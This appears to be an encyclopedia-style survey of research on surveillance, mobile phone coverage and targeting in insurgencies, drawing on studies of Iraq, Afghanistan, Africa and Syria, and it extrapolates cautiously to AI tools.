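# AI Surveillance and Targeting in Wars Between Insurgents and Weak States

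## Insurgency, weak states and the fight for information

AI surveillance and targeting in irregular war means using software that learns from data to find, recognise and attack people in conflicts between a government and rebels who hide among civilians. Governments with thin armies and poor intelligence buy camera networks, phone interception, armed drones and software to sort the data they collect. Their opponents buy small commercial drones and use the same phones, messaging apps and AI models as everyone else. Researchers have measured the effects of phones, surveillance systems and drones far more often than those of AI itself, and much of what can be said about AI in these wars is therefore extrapolated from older tools.

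An insurgency is an armed struggle against a government by people too weak to beat its army in open battle. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, treat it as a technique rather than a cause. Small, lightly armed bands wage guerrilla war from rural bases, and communists, Islamists, ethnic nationalists and drug traffickers have all fought this way. These fighters are called insurgents or rebels. Political scientists call the government side, including foreign troops who fight for it, the incumbent. The result is irregular war, which has no clear front lines and in which the weaker side hides and raids. It is the more common and deadlier kind of war. Fearon and Laitin count about 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, with at least 16.2 million dead, five times the toll of wars between states. The median civil war lasted about six years, compared with less than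 three months for the median war between states.

### Why weak states breed insurgency

A weak state is one whose administration, police and army do not reliably reach much of its territory. Fearon and Laitin's explanation of why such states suffer insurgencies starts with the rebels' weakness. Active fighters often number only in the hundreds or low thousands, even in wars that kill many thousands of civilians. A government that knew who they were and how to find them could destroy them fairly easily, even with a poor army. So the rebels have to hide. Mountains and a border with a friendly country help, but above all the rebels need local people not to turn them in.

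Those neighbours need not sympathise with the rebels. Rebels who know who is doing what in a village can credibly threaten to punish anyone who talks, and Fearon and Laitin think this local knowledge matters more than shared ethnicity or grievance. The government must separate fighters from bystanders without wrecking the bystanders' lives, and rich, well-trained armies have failed at this. Fearon and Laitin write that for poor states the problem "appears to be nearly insoluble", because such states cannot stop field commanders from abusing their power, or else let soldiers loot in place of pay, and the looting keeps the insurgency going.

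Fearon and Laitin studied 161 countries, using income per head as a stand-in for the strength of the state. With other factors at typical values, a country near the bottom of the income scale had an 18% chance of a civil war breaking out over a decade, compared with 11% for a country near the middle and 1% for one near the top. Once they allowed for income, ethnic and religious diversity made no clear difference. But income reflects more than the strength of the state, since poor countries also have more young men with few better options than fighting. Fearon and Laitin answer that the share of young men in the population and the rate of male schooling predict war less well than income does, but they admit that this does not settle the question.

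*State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, an essay on the civil war literature, warns of another problem with the label "weak state". Scholars often use it almost circularly, treating a war as proof of the weakness that is supposed to explain it. The essay proposes breaking state capacity into its components and examining each one. This is good advice for studying surveillance technology, since a government can buy excellent cameras and still have no soldiers who can reach the village being watched.

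### Who and where the rebels are

Kalyvas calls the incumbent's difficulty in identifying insurgents the identification problem. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2006) gives examples from Napoleon's Spain to Iraq. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam in 1966–8 made any contact with the enemy. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. An Indian officer in Kashmir told a journalist that very few militants were left. When the journalist asked why India then kept half a million men there, the officer replied, "you don't know who they are."

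Insurgents face the problem too, because anyone around them may be an informer. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people to betrayal from within than to German action.

Civilians hold the missing information, but their behaviour is a poor guide to their loyalties. Kalyvas retells an account of a Vietnamese village where a farmer might play the outraged peasant at a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. The Vietcong reported 90% support in the village, while the village chief reported that more than 95% had voted, nearly all of them for anti-communists. Software that infers allegiance from recorded behaviour would have classified the same farmer as a supporter of both sides.

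### Selective and indiscriminate violence

Both sides use violence to stop civilians from helping the enemy. Violence is selective when the attacker tries to establish what a particular person did, and indiscriminate when the attacker punishes a family, village or ethnic group for what someone in it did. Kalyvas argues that only selective violence deters. If soldiers kill people for informing, a villager can stay alive by not informing. If they burn whichever village is nearest to the ambush, obeying them doesn't keep a villager safe, and joining the rebels may be the better choice. In occupied Poland, for example, members of the resistance often had better false papers than people who kept out of trouble, and a network that would hide them or bribe officials after an arrest.

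On this account, indiscriminate violence persists because it requires little information. Shelling a village requires only its location, while selective violence requires detailed information about individuals, which the killer mostly has to get from their neighbours. Incumbents use indiscriminate violence more than rebels do because they usually know less, though rebels also use it where they have no informants.

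Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture. Many anecdotes support it, but nobody has run controlled comparisons, and a few detailed studies found that mass reprisals sometimes worked. One Vietcong cadre thought the movement grew weaker in villages that the government shelled often. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, still described research on how violence affects military outcomes as only emerging. Meserole (2018), in *Wars of None*, also complains that writers who see insurgency as a contest over information pass too quickly over "brute force", such as mass imprisonment, forced resettlement and even mass killing. The safest reading is that indiscriminate violence tends to help the other side when that side can offer protection. Where no organisation can do so, terrified people may simply submit.

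Violence deters people only if they believe it is selective. An army that kills a few individuals at random can seem well informed, while a strike on a rebel whom an algorithm has correctly identified deters nobody if the neighbours think the choice was arbitrary.

Kalyvas extends this argument by dividing territory into five zones, from full incumbent control (zone 1) to full insurgent control (zone 5), with control evenly split in zone 3. A villager who denounces a neighbour gains something, perhaps the removal of a personal enemy, but risks being denounced to the other side by the victim's family. His numerical illustration treats the benefit as a gain of 33 and the villager's own death as a loss of 100, so denouncing is worthwhile only where the chance of a fatal reprisal is below about one in three. The risk is that low where one side is strong enough to protect its informers.

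Selective killing should concentrate in zones 2 and 4, where one side dominates without full control, because there are still collaborators to find and people feel safe enough to name them. In zone 3, helping the enemy is common but everyone is afraid to denounce, so selective killing drops. In zones 1 and 5 there is hardly anyone left to denounce, and any violence is probably indiscriminate and committed by the side that is shut out. A district with little violence may therefore be under full rebel control.

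### The three-player game

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models the struggle for information mathematically as a game between an incumbent, a rebel group and a community that knows something about the rebels.

1. Chance sets the community's leaning towards the rebels, *n*. Only the community knows it.
2. The incumbent chooses how much to spend on services, *g*, and on military effort, *m*. At the same time the rebels choose how much violence, *v*, to attempt against the incumbent.
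3. The community sees all this and decides how much information, *i*, to pass on anonymously, from none (0) to everything (1).
4. Either the incumbent or the rebels end up in control of the area. The chance that it is the incumbent is *h(m)* × *i*, where *h(m)* rises from 0 towards 1 as military effort grows.

The community compares life under the incumbent government with life under the rebels. Under the incumbent it gets services but dislikes who is in charge, which is worth *g* − *n*. Under the rebels it loses the services and suffers from the fighting, for instance as bystanders in ambushes, which is worth −*v*. It therefore informs on the rebels when *n* < *g* + *v*. Rebel violence makes people more likely to inform, so rebels who want to stay hidden must limit their violence. Services also make people more likely to inform, so even a government that cares nothing for the villagers will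 provide some to get tips, meaning information about insurgents that civilians give to the authorities.

The model can be extended in two ways. First, rebels can punish a community that informs (*r*) and run services of their own, such as courts (*s*), so the condition for informing becomes *n* < *g* + *v* − (*r* + *s*). Second, the incumbent's forces can hurt bystanders. If a share *d* of the suffering from violence continues even under the incumbent, the condition is *n* < *g* + (1 − *d*)*v*. With invented values of *n* = 5, *g* = 3 and *v* = 4, and neither extension, the community informs because 5 is less than 7. Rebel punishment of 2 and rebel services of 1 reduce the right-hand side to 4, so the community keeps quiet. The right-hand side also falls to 4 if there is no rebel punishment or services but careless soldiers raise *d* to three quarters.

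The test of the model used 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces between 2004 and 2008, district by district. Reconstruction money was associated with more violence, because commanders spent it where the fighting was. Once local conditions were taken into account, the relationship reversed. From 2007 on, each extra dollar per person that American commanders spent on local projects was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people per half year, compared with an average of 58.6 over the whole period. Small projects worked about five times better. Spending outside the commanders' programme, which made up roughly nine tenths of all reconstruction money, had no such effect.

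This fits the theory but does not prove its central step, because Berman and colleagues did not observe the tips. They concede that new jobs, or local leaders won over by the money, could produce the same pattern. Phone networks offer a closer test because they make informing easy and hard to trace.

For weak states the more serious limit is *h(m)*. Berman and colleagues assume an incumbent that can act on what it learns, as American forces in Iraq could, and they set rural African insurgencies apart for this reason. The chance of control is the product of *h(m)* and the information civilians share, so even perfect information helps little if the army cannot reach the place. If *h(m)* is 0.2, a village that tells everything gives the incumbent only a one-in-five chance. Some governments may not try at all. Berman and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientist Luke Condra that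 many African states leave weak rebels on their periphery alone.

### Where technology enters

Technology can change this contest through five channels. What follows about AI is mostly extrapolation from what the software can already do elsewhere.

- Coordinating is getting fighters, supplies and orders to the right place at the right time, and cheap AI can translate messages and draft plans for groups that have no trained staff.
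- Informing is civilians passing on tips, which AI can transcribe, translate and rank in languages the officers do not speak, and which it can also fake in bulk.
- Watching is collecting images, calls and locations, and here AI goes through hours of video that no one has time to view.
- Identifying is deciding that a face, voice or phone belongs to a particular person and that this person is an insurgent; AI makes such judgements fast and in large numbers, mistakes included.
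- Striking is hitting the target, and object-recognition software can let a cheap drone find or follow one with less help from a skilled pilot.

Each side can use all five. Meserole describes a new option for incumbents. With enough sensors and computing power, a "big brother" strategy might bypass civilians altogether instead of courting or terrorising them. In the model, this would give the incumbent information that does not depend on the community's choice, and it could reach into zones where nobody dares to denounce. It would also weaken the incumbent's reason to provide services, since in the model the incumbent provides them to get tips. This last effect is inferred from the equations, and no one has shown it happening. Whether all this favours rebels or governments on balance is disputed.

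### What studies count

Researchers judge these tools by different measures: the number of attacks, deaths, who holds territory, whether the government survives, and harm to civilians. Trends in these measures often diverge.

Attacks are the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. The Iraqi records left out Coalition raids and air strikes in which nobody shot back, so they measure rebel activity rather than how violent a place was. Attacks can also fall because the rebels have taken control of the district. Counts of the dead depend on who labels them. German soldiers in occupied Greece tended to treat any man they found in a guerrilla area as a guerrilla, and reported far more guerrilla dead than the partisans did.

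Territory is closer to what both sides want, but it needs a careful definition. For Kalyvas, the incumbent controls a place only if its troops and officials can move there safely by day and by night. A garrison town surrounded by hostile countryside would fail this test. It takes years to see whether a government survives. The civil wars under way in 1999 had lasted about 15 years on average, so six months of good results on any other measure are weak evidence of who will be in power at the end.

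Harm to civilians, which covers killings, arrests and expulsions by either side, can rise while attacks on soldiers fall. In the model of Berman and colleagues, better services lead civilians to inform more, so rebels attack the incumbent less but have more occasions to punish informers. A tip line could plausibly have the same effect, reducing ambushes but increasing killings of villagers. Much of this harm would have been missing from the Iraqi data, because they recorded violence against civilians only where American troops were present.

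## Mobile phone coverage and insurgent violence

If civilians hold the information that decides an insurgency, anything that lets them pass it on safely should hurt the rebels. Mobile phones offer the best test of this idea so far, because networks expanded during several wars within a few years and researchers can compare tower locations with records of attacks. In Africa, areas with coverage had more recorded violence, while in Iraq and Afghanistan new or better coverage was associated with fewer attacks. These results differ partly because of who recorded the attacks, and probably also because of what each government could do with a tip.

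### How a phone network helps each side

Mobile phone coverage gives rebels a cheap way to coordinate. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach 2013) describes two problems that phones ease. The first is free riding. Fighters risk their lives, but the whole population benefits if the rebellion succeeds, so each fighter has a reason to leave the danger to others. Phones help by letting commanders monitor distant units. The second problem is timing. Scattered bands have to reach the same place at the same time and then get away, which is hard in regions that never had landlines. Not every fighter needs a phone, since a unit or a village can share one. Pierskalla and Hollenbach expect rural rebels to gain more than urban protesters, who can already find each other easily.

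Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, describe how rebels in Iraq also used phones to set off improvised explosive devices (homemade bombs, usually planted by the road). They could call a phone wired to the charge, or keep a call open so that the bomb went off when an army jammer cut the connection. A spotter could also phone when a convoy was passing, so the person at the trigger no longer had to see the road.

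Mobile phone coverage gives civilians a safer way to inform on insurgents. Few Iraqis had landlines, and meeting a soldier in person could be fatal. With a mobile phone, they could call from a private place or send a text that nobody could overhear. The American-led Coalition set up a national tip line and budgeted nearly $10 million to advertise it. In Baghdad the advertisements invited people to "fight the war in secret". In the model of Berman and colleagues, safer communication reduces the rebels' ability to punish informers, so a village will tolerate less rebel violence before it informs.

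Mobile phone coverage lets governments collect signals intelligence, meaning information drawn from intercepted calls, messages and device locations. Phone monitoring helped American forces find and kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. It also lets an army strike a particular commander instead of a neighbourhood, which should make bystanders less hostile to the army.

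A new tower does all of this at once, and theory alone cannot tell which effect is largest.

### More recorded violence in Africa

Pierskalla and Hollenbach divided Africa into 10,674 squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres. They recorded which squares had any second-generation (2G) coverage, which carries calls and texts, in early 2007. They then looked for organised violence in the same squares in 2008, using the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish database that draws largely on news reports. An event counted if it killed at least one person and belonged to a conflict with at least 25 deaths. The study covers more than insurgency, because it includes fighting between armed groups and attacks on civilians as well as battles with the government. Phone coverage reached 37% of the squares, and 3.3% had violence.

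Companies build towers where there are people and money, so simply comparing covered and uncovered squares would mislead. Pierskalla and Hollenbach controlled for population, income per head, mountains, irrigation, earlier conflict, and distance to the capital and the border. With all of these at their average, a square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence in 2008. Coverage added about half a percentage point in the basic model, and between one and three points in models that also controlled for differences between countries. The chance of violence therefore stayed low, but the relative increase ranged from 50% to nearly 300%.

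Violence might also influence where phone companies build. Pierskalla and Hollenbach therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects coverage but should have no other connection with violence. They chose the World Bank's score for the quality of each country's business regulation, because well-regulated markets attract more phone companies. The estimated effect was still positive, but at 18 to 29 percentage points it was implausibly large, since only 3.3% of squares saw any violence. A more believable check followed the same squares from 2008 to 2010 and found that violence became about 1.2 percentage points more likely once coverage arrived. This comparison removes every fixed difference between squares, but it relies on a small group, because the covered share rose only from 36.9% to 42.5%, a net gain of roughly 600 squares.

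Because violence spreads, Pierskalla and Hollenbach ran a robustness test that also allowed for fighting in neighbouring squares the year before, and the result was weaker. The effect of coverage narrowly missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance in the basic models, but it remained clear in the models that allowed for differences between countries.

### The reporting-bias objection

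Phone coverage could raise the number of reported attacks without causing any, because attacks in places without a signal may never reach a journalist. Pierskalla and Hollenbach gave several reasons to discount this problem. The Uppsala coders use local newspapers, radio and expert knowledge as well as international news, and killings are more newsworthy than strikes or marches. The estimated effect of coverage was weaker far from the capital, where reporting should depend most on phones. The database's record of violence in Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991–2002 also matched a household survey well, although the areas of fighting had no phone coverage.

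*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2016) tests whether mobile coverage only appears to increase violence because it makes attacks more likely to be reported. Weidmann took a log of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, kept by American and allied forces, and marked which attacks had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with mobile coverage were more likely to appear, even after he controlled for other differences. Mobile coverage seemed to increase violence when he used only the attacks reported in the news, but he found no effect when he used the full military log.

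No such log exists for the whole of Africa, so Weidmann devised an indirect test. An attack that kills one person may go unreported where there is no phone signal, but one that kills twenty will make the news anyway. If reporting bias produces the result, the apparent effect of coverage should shrink as attacks get larger. It did shrink in the African data, and Weidmann concluded that reporting bias may drive much of the effect. However, the same pattern would appear if phones helped rebels more with small ambushes than with large assaults.

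Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data* (2017). They reran the severity test in several ways and extended it to the data that follow the same squares over several years. Many attacks have the same small death toll, so how the analyst orders them affects which count as severe. In one version, they broke these ties with the highest available estimate of deaths. The results changed little, and they saw no sign of reporting bias in them.

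Shapiro and Weidmann also pointed out that news reports often name the nearest large town instead of the exact site, and large towns get phone coverage first. An ambush in an uncovered valley can therefore enter the database as an ambush in a covered town. Pierskalla and Hollenbach had partly addressed this by repeating their analysis with only the events that coders could place fairly exactly, and they got the same results. Shapiro and Weidmann calculated that, to wipe out the African result, reporting bias would have to be about 78% as large as the bias already removed by comparing each square with itself. They doubted that it was strong enough to explain the whole result, but concluded that the true effect was probably substantially smaller than the published one.

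Researchers agree that mobile phone coverage and recorded violence are correlated in Africa, but they dispute the size of the correlation. The real effect may be well under one percentage point a year, or zero. Still, nothing in the African data resembles the fall in violence that other researchers found in Iraq.

### Fewer attacks in Iraq

At the start of 2004, fewer than one in ten Iraqis lived in an area with mobile coverage. Five years later one company, Zain, reported more than ten million subscribers. Zain gave Shapiro and Weidmann the location and start date of its towers, and they compared these with the military attack records that Berman and colleagues had used. Reporting bias is less of a concern with these records, because soldiers recorded attacks on themselves whether or not the local population had phones.

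The timing of construction matters to the study because if Zain had built wherever it expected calm, towers would seem to reduce violence. Shapiro and Weidmann learned from the engineers and managers who built the network that the company chose areas for expansion once a year on marketing grounds. The month each tower went live then depended on officials' decisions and disputes over land ownership, since companies tried to secure all their sites at once and built on whichever became available. Shapiro and Weidmann also checked whether violence in one period predicted when towers appeared in the next, and found no consistent pattern across years.

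They first compared the monthly change in the number of towers in 63 districts with the change in attacks the following month. In the strictest version, a rise of one standard deviation in new towers (1.8 towers) was followed by 1.1 fewer attacks in an average district, a fall of about 10%. The effect faded after about two months. All seven versions of the analysis showed a fall in attacks, but only two were statistically significant at the 5% level, so the district evidence is only suggestive.

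The fall in attacks was concentrated in Sunni and mixed districts, where most of the fighting took place. The same rise in towers preceded 3.9 fewer attacks there, or about 12%, and almost no change in Kurdish and Shia districts. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that phones mattered most in Sunni areas because the Coalition had the most trouble recruiting informers there and the rebels watched their neighbours most closely.

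The analysis of individual towers is more convincing. Shapiro and Weidmann counted attacks near each of 1,859 towers, within four kilometres in towns and twelve in the countryside, in the 120 days before and after the tower went live. Some towers brought a signal to places that had none, while others only added capacity where people could already call. Attacks dropped only around the towers that brought new coverage. If Zain were simply good at predicting calm, attacks should have dropped around both kinds.

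When at least half of a tower's area was newly covered, attacks per fifteen days fell by 0.67 more than around towers that added capacity, a difference of about 40% of the average level. Shapiro and Weidmann also give a larger figure, more than half of the average, which seems to include a small fall around all towers that could easily be due to chance. The estimate weakened as they raised the share of new coverage required to count a tower as new, and at 90% it was no longer statistically significant. That cutoff puts a tower with 80% new coverage in the comparison group, which makes the loss of significance less worrying. When they dropped the in-between towers, the effect became larger.

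Bomb attacks fell the most, even though the new phone coverage gave rebels more ways to set off bombs. Mortar and rocket fire rose slightly around the new towers. Rebels can fire mortars from several kilometres away, so they may have switched to these weapons to avoid entering villages where many people had phones.

Insurgents could also have moved their ambushes down the road, in which case a new tower would have reduced violence locally but not nationally. Shapiro and Weidmann counted attacks in a four-kilometre ring just outside each newly covered area and found that violence fell there too, faster than around older coverage. This is evidence against displacement over short distances, but it is weaker evidence on whether rebels moved to another province.

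It is harder to establish whether tips or interception caused the decline, since armies classify their records of both. Shapiro and Weidmann tried to infer the cause from where violence fell. They argued that intercepted calls mostly help to find senior commanders, who travel widely, so interception should reduce violence across a district but not specifically around a new tower. Tips come from neighbours who saw something, so they should reduce violence near the tower as well. Violence fell at both levels, and most of all in Sunni areas, so they favour tips as the explanation. This inference is plausible but not conclusive, because an intercepted call can also lead soldiers to a bomb-maker who works in one village, which would reduce attacks near the tower without anyone informing.

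The towers cost $50,000 to $200,000 each, which was cheap by the standards of a war. But Shapiro and Weidmann expect similar results only where security forces have a "robust ability to act" on the information, as the Americans in Iraq did.

### The edge of the signal in Afghanistan

The Iraqi design would not work in Afghanistan because the country's largest phone company considered violence when deciding where to build towers, as Shapiro knew from working with it. *Mobile Phone Access and Insurgent Violence* (Gonzalez 2022) uses hills to get around this problem.

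A tower's signal weakens with distance, and ridges bend or block it. Engineers can predict signal strength at any point from the tower's position, height and frequency and the shape of the land. Gonzalez did this for every square kilometre of Afghanistan in 2012, using tower locations from the national regulator, 30-metre elevation data and a standard American model of radio propagation.

A phone works only above a minimum signal, which Gonzalez set at -97 decibel-milliwatts, the point at which a handset goes from one bar to no service. The company chose where to put the tower, but nobody chose which side of this limit a particular hillside ten kilometres away would fall on. Comparing places just above and just below the limit, a method called regression discontinuity, should therefore isolate the effect of coverage.

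In 2012, the chance of at least one attack in a given square kilometre was about 4% in places just below the limit and 2.4 percentage points lower in places just above it. The chance of a bomb explosion was 1.8% just below the limit and 0.8 points lower just above it. With further controls, the estimated difference in the chance of an attack was about two points.

The estimates consistently show a fall, but they differ in its size. Gonzalez also looked at villages instead of squares and found a fall of 11 percentage points from 41%, or about a quarter. Comparing each square with the one next to it gives a fall about as large as the average level of attacks, which cannot be right because it would mean that phone coverage nearly eliminated them.

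There are three reasons for caution about this unfinished working paper. First, engineers put the minimum signal anywhere from -95 to -105, and Gonzalez picked -97 partly because the graphs showed a clear drop in attacks there. Choosing the cut-off by looking at the outcome makes it easier to find an effect by chance. Second, within a narrow band around the cut-off, covered squares had an average elevation of 1,487 metres and uncovered ones 814. Gonzalez controls for elevation and slope, but such a large gap makes it harder to believe that the two groups differ only in signal. Third, rebels who know where the dead zones are could move their attacks there, which would produce a drop at the cut-off without reducing attacks overall.

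Afghanistan also offers some evidence on how phone coverage affects violence. Gonzalez measured the share of bombs that soldiers found and cleared before they went off. Within two kilometres of a village, coverage raised this share by almost 14 percentage points from 60%, but farther away it made no difference. This fits the idea that people phoned in tips, since villagers can see someone burying a bomb nearby. Attacks fell by roughly half both near villages and elsewhere. The share of squares with attacks fell by five points from 9% near villages, and by one point from 2% elsewhere.

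Gonzalez's most revealing comparison is between Pashtun villages of the Durrani confederation, to which President Hamid Karzai belonged, and those of the Ghilzai confederation, which produced most of the early Taliban leadership. In Durrani villages, coverage reduced the chance of any attack by 14 percentage points from 68%, but it made no measurable difference in Ghilzai villages. The paper's abstract contradicts this by claiming that the effect holds where people favour the insurgents. The results instead suggest that phone coverage does not turn sympathisers into informers, although the Ghilzai estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

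Other evidence from Afghanistan suggests that people with a signal do report what they see. In *Cell Phone Access and Election Fraud* (2021), Gonzalez found that the share of fraudulent votes was four percentage points lower at polling centres just inside phone coverage than at those just outside, probably because phones made it easier for citizens to monitor the count.

Weidmann found no effect using military records of the same war. Gonzalez used a different method that better accounts for companies avoiding dangerous places. Coverage does not seem to have increased insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and may have reduced them, though the size of any reduction is unknown.

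### When coverage helps rebels and when it helps the government

Shapiro and Siegel (2015), in *Coordination and Security*, built a model to explain why the same technology might have opposite effects. They start from the game of Berman and colleagues but take the government's spending as fixed and add phones. The government's chance of controlling the area becomes

*p* = *γ* × (*i* + *e*)

where *i* is what the villagers tell, *e* is what the government learns by other means such as interception, and *γ* (gamma) is its ability to turn information into control. Phones can raise *e*. They can raise *γ*, if forces can act on a call while it is still fresh. They raise *α* (alpha), the chance that an informer escapes punishment. And they lower the rebels' cost of organising violence.

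In the simplified version that Gonzalez uses, and leaving out the cost of making contact, telling everything raises the government's chance of control by *γ*. The village still weighs services (*g*), its leaning towards the rebels (*n*), rebel violence (*v*) and punishment (*r*), but it now informs when

*γ*(*g* − *n* + *v*) > (1 − *α*)*r*

Phones raise *α*, and so lower the limit that rebel violence must stay under if the village is to keep quiet.

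The effect can go either way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose *n* = 5, *g* = 3 and *r* = 4, and the government is strong, with *γ* = 0.8. Without phones, the village informs once violence exceeds 7. If phones let half of all informers escape punishment, that limit falls to 4.5. Rebels who would prefer a violence level of 8 must then cut back, and easier coordination does not help them because they are constrained by the limit, not their capacity.

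If the government is weak, with *γ* = 0.2, villagers gain little from informing because the army will probably not come, so the limit on violence is 22 without phones and 12 with them. Rebels who want a violence level of 8 are well below either limit. If phones make organising easier and the rebels now want 10, violence rises from 8 to 10.

This explanation fits Iraq and Africa well. Shapiro and Siegel, however, designed their model for governments that could hold an area once they knew who the rebels were, such as Colombia's, or Britain's in Northern Ireland. They say it is the wrong model for wars against low-capacity states such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the weak-government half of the example goes beyond the model's stated range. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reach the same explanation without a model, arguing that African armies mostly lacked the ability to monitor phones and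 that few African countries had programmes that encouraged people to report rebels.

In the model, villagers seldom inform because rebels hold back to avoid being informed on. A government that judged a tip line by the number of calls could therefore close it as a failure while it was keeping the rebels in check. If the government makes poor use of information, however, rebels may prefer to fight at full strength and accept that villagers will inform.

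To predict how phones will affect a given war, Shapiro and Siegel suggest asking whether texting would protect informers whom rebels can now punish, whether the government can both intercept calls and act on them quickly, and whether the rebels' tactics depend on phones, as bombings often do. The effect also depends on how easily people could communicate before phones arrived. In the Niger Delta, where people travel a lot and the state polices little, rebels could already organise, so phones would help them little and might help the police. In Syria, the government had trouble targeting individual rebels, and Shapiro and Siegel expected the decline of phone service in rebel areas mainly to make it harder for rebels to organise.

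Shapiro and Siegel mention that the findings could also be reconciled if phones make an area more likely to see any violence but reduce the number of attacks where a war is already under way. The African study mainly measured whether a square had any violence, while the Iraqi one counted attacks in a country at war. But Pierskalla and Hollenbach also counted events and found more of them in areas with coverage, which this explanation does not predict.

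No one has settled the matter with a direct comparison, such as the same analysis across many countries with a measure of how well each government can act on a tip. These studies also cover only the period from 2004 to 2012, when people used the networks for calls and texts. Mobile internet probably changes the terms of the model, because encrypted messaging makes rebels' conversations harder to intercept, which lowers *e*, while civilians can still send tips, now with a photograph and a location. The balance would get worse for a government that depends on interception, but it might not for one that depends on willing informers.

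### What rebels did to the towers

From about 2008 the Taliban threatened Afghan phone companies and destroyed some of their towers. They also ordered companies to switch off all towers at night, and by 2010 companies were complying. Shapiro and Weidmann report that the largest provider often had to switch towers off and on at the request of local Taliban commanders.

The usual explanation for the Taliban's order to switch off phone towers at night is that they wanted to stop villagers from calling in tips. Villagers can call unobserved at night, which is also when fighters move and plant bombs. The Taliban may also have feared tracking, since foreign forces cannot use a dead network to find where a commander is sleeping. Either way, the order shows that the Taliban expected a working network to hurt them more than it helped them at night. Shapiro and Siegel think that Taliban fighters already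 avoided phones because foreign forces intercepted calls so easily. If so, switching the towers off did them little harm. They left the network running by day, which suggests that they had some use for it or did not want to provoke everyone else who did.

The shutdowns also complicate Gonzalez's result. The radio model assumes that every tower is on, so where the Taliban had turned the signal off for half the day, the map shows coverage that people did not have. This error would tend to hide part of any real effect.

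The Naxalites, Maoist rebels in central and eastern India, also attacked phone towers. The Indian government responded by planning new towers inside police bases, where guards could protect them. This keeps the phone network working, but it only helps if villagers are willing to call the police and officers are willing to leave the base to respond.

Iraqi rebels, by contrast, bombed water and electricity systems but spared the phone network. In 2005 the head of Iraq's communications regulator complained that rebels were threatening companies for building too slowly. "Terrorists like mobile companies," he said. Yet the network seems to have reduced the rebels' attacks, and Shapiro and Siegel conclude that they must have miscalculated. They also suggest that al-Qaeda in Iraq in particular might have wanted phones because its strategy was to provoke Shia militias into attacking Sunnis and then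 have the Sunnis organise in response, which would have been easier if people could call one another.

How rebels treat phone towers is therefore good evidence of what they fear, but weaker evidence of what harms them. If the Iraqi rebels could be wrong about phones, the Taliban could be too, although Gonzalez's estimates suggest they were not.

In Afghanistan, some officials argued that foreign donors should not work with phone companies that switched off their towers on Taliban orders. Shapiro and Weidmann think a network that works only during the day is still worth subsidising, at least where government forces are highly capable. Their findings give no reason to expect the same benefit where government soldiers seldom leave the district capital.

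## Digital surveillance and state repression

A tip line works only if people choose to call it. Digital surveillance gives a government information about people without their cooperation, so in principle it could replace informers where people are too afraid to talk. The strongest evidence that it works comes from China, whose police can reach any district. The most detailed measurements from a civil war come from Syria. African governments have spent more than $2 billion on similar equipment, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it helps them find rebels.

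### What the tools need

Governments intercept communications at a phone company or internet provider, so they have to own the company or be able to compel it. They also need a register of who owns each number and analysts who speak the language. Encrypted messaging apps hide the content of messages from the company, but the company still knows roughly where each phone is.

Spyware, a program that an attacker plants on a phone, gets round encryption by copying messages as the owner reads and writes them. Because the attacker must first choose whose phone to infect, spyware is better at revealing a known suspect's contacts than at finding unknown suspects. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria combined spyware with cruder methods. The political scientist Anita Gohdes wrote in Good Authority, a site where researchers summarise their work, that the government reportedly launched attacks that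 let a third party read and change Syrians' Facebook content, and also tortured people for their passwords.

A camera network with facial recognition compares the faces it films with a gallery of photographs. It can identify only people who are in the gallery, usually because they have an identity card or a police record. It also needs electricity, a fast connection and an officer close enough to act on a match.

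Internet control covers blocking websites, slowing connections and shutting them down. It takes few staff, but the government must control the points where traffic enters the country. In 2011 Syria depended mainly on one state-owned provider, and Iran's international internet traffic still runs through two entities, according to a CPH Tech Policy Brief in which Gohdes summarises her 2023 book, *Repression in the Digital Age*.

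When judges review warrants for any of these tools, police have to explain whom they are watching and why, and suspects can challenge mistaken matches. Without that check, officers can use the same equipment against rebels, opposition politicians or personal enemies, and nobody corrects their errors. *The internet and state repression* (2018) compares many countries and finds that internet access did more to restrain repression in democracies, especially those with strong limits on executive power. Filming an abuse protects people much less if no institution can punish the abuser.

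### Internet access and targeted killing in Syria

A government at war can monitor what people write online to work out whom to arrest or kill. Cutting off the internet makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government then loses the information it needs to pick out individuals. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, therefore expected governments to use targeted violence where they provided access and untargeted violence where they restricted it. She expected surveillance to help most in areas that the government did not fully control.

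Gohdes used text-classification software to sort recorded killings in Syria into targeted and untargeted ones, and compared them with internet access in different parts of the country. Government violence tended to be highly targeted where the government provided access, and more of it was untargeted where the government slowed or cut the internet. Digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground who could collect intelligence.

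This fits Kalyvas's account of contested territory, where neighbours know who the rebels are but are afraid to denounce them. A government that intercepts messages does not need neighbours to take that risk. The CPH Tech Policy Brief also notes that online surveillance saves a government the long work of building a network of trustworthy local agents, which weak states lack.

Shelling could also explain why regions with poor internet access had many untargeted deaths. It destroys phone masts and kills people indiscriminately, so a heavily shelled region would have both even if the government had made no decision about the internet. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedoms, reported that damage to infrastructure had cut parts of Aleppo off from the internet for seven months. It also reported that the authorities shut down the internet before offensives, so each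 explanation probably holds in some places.

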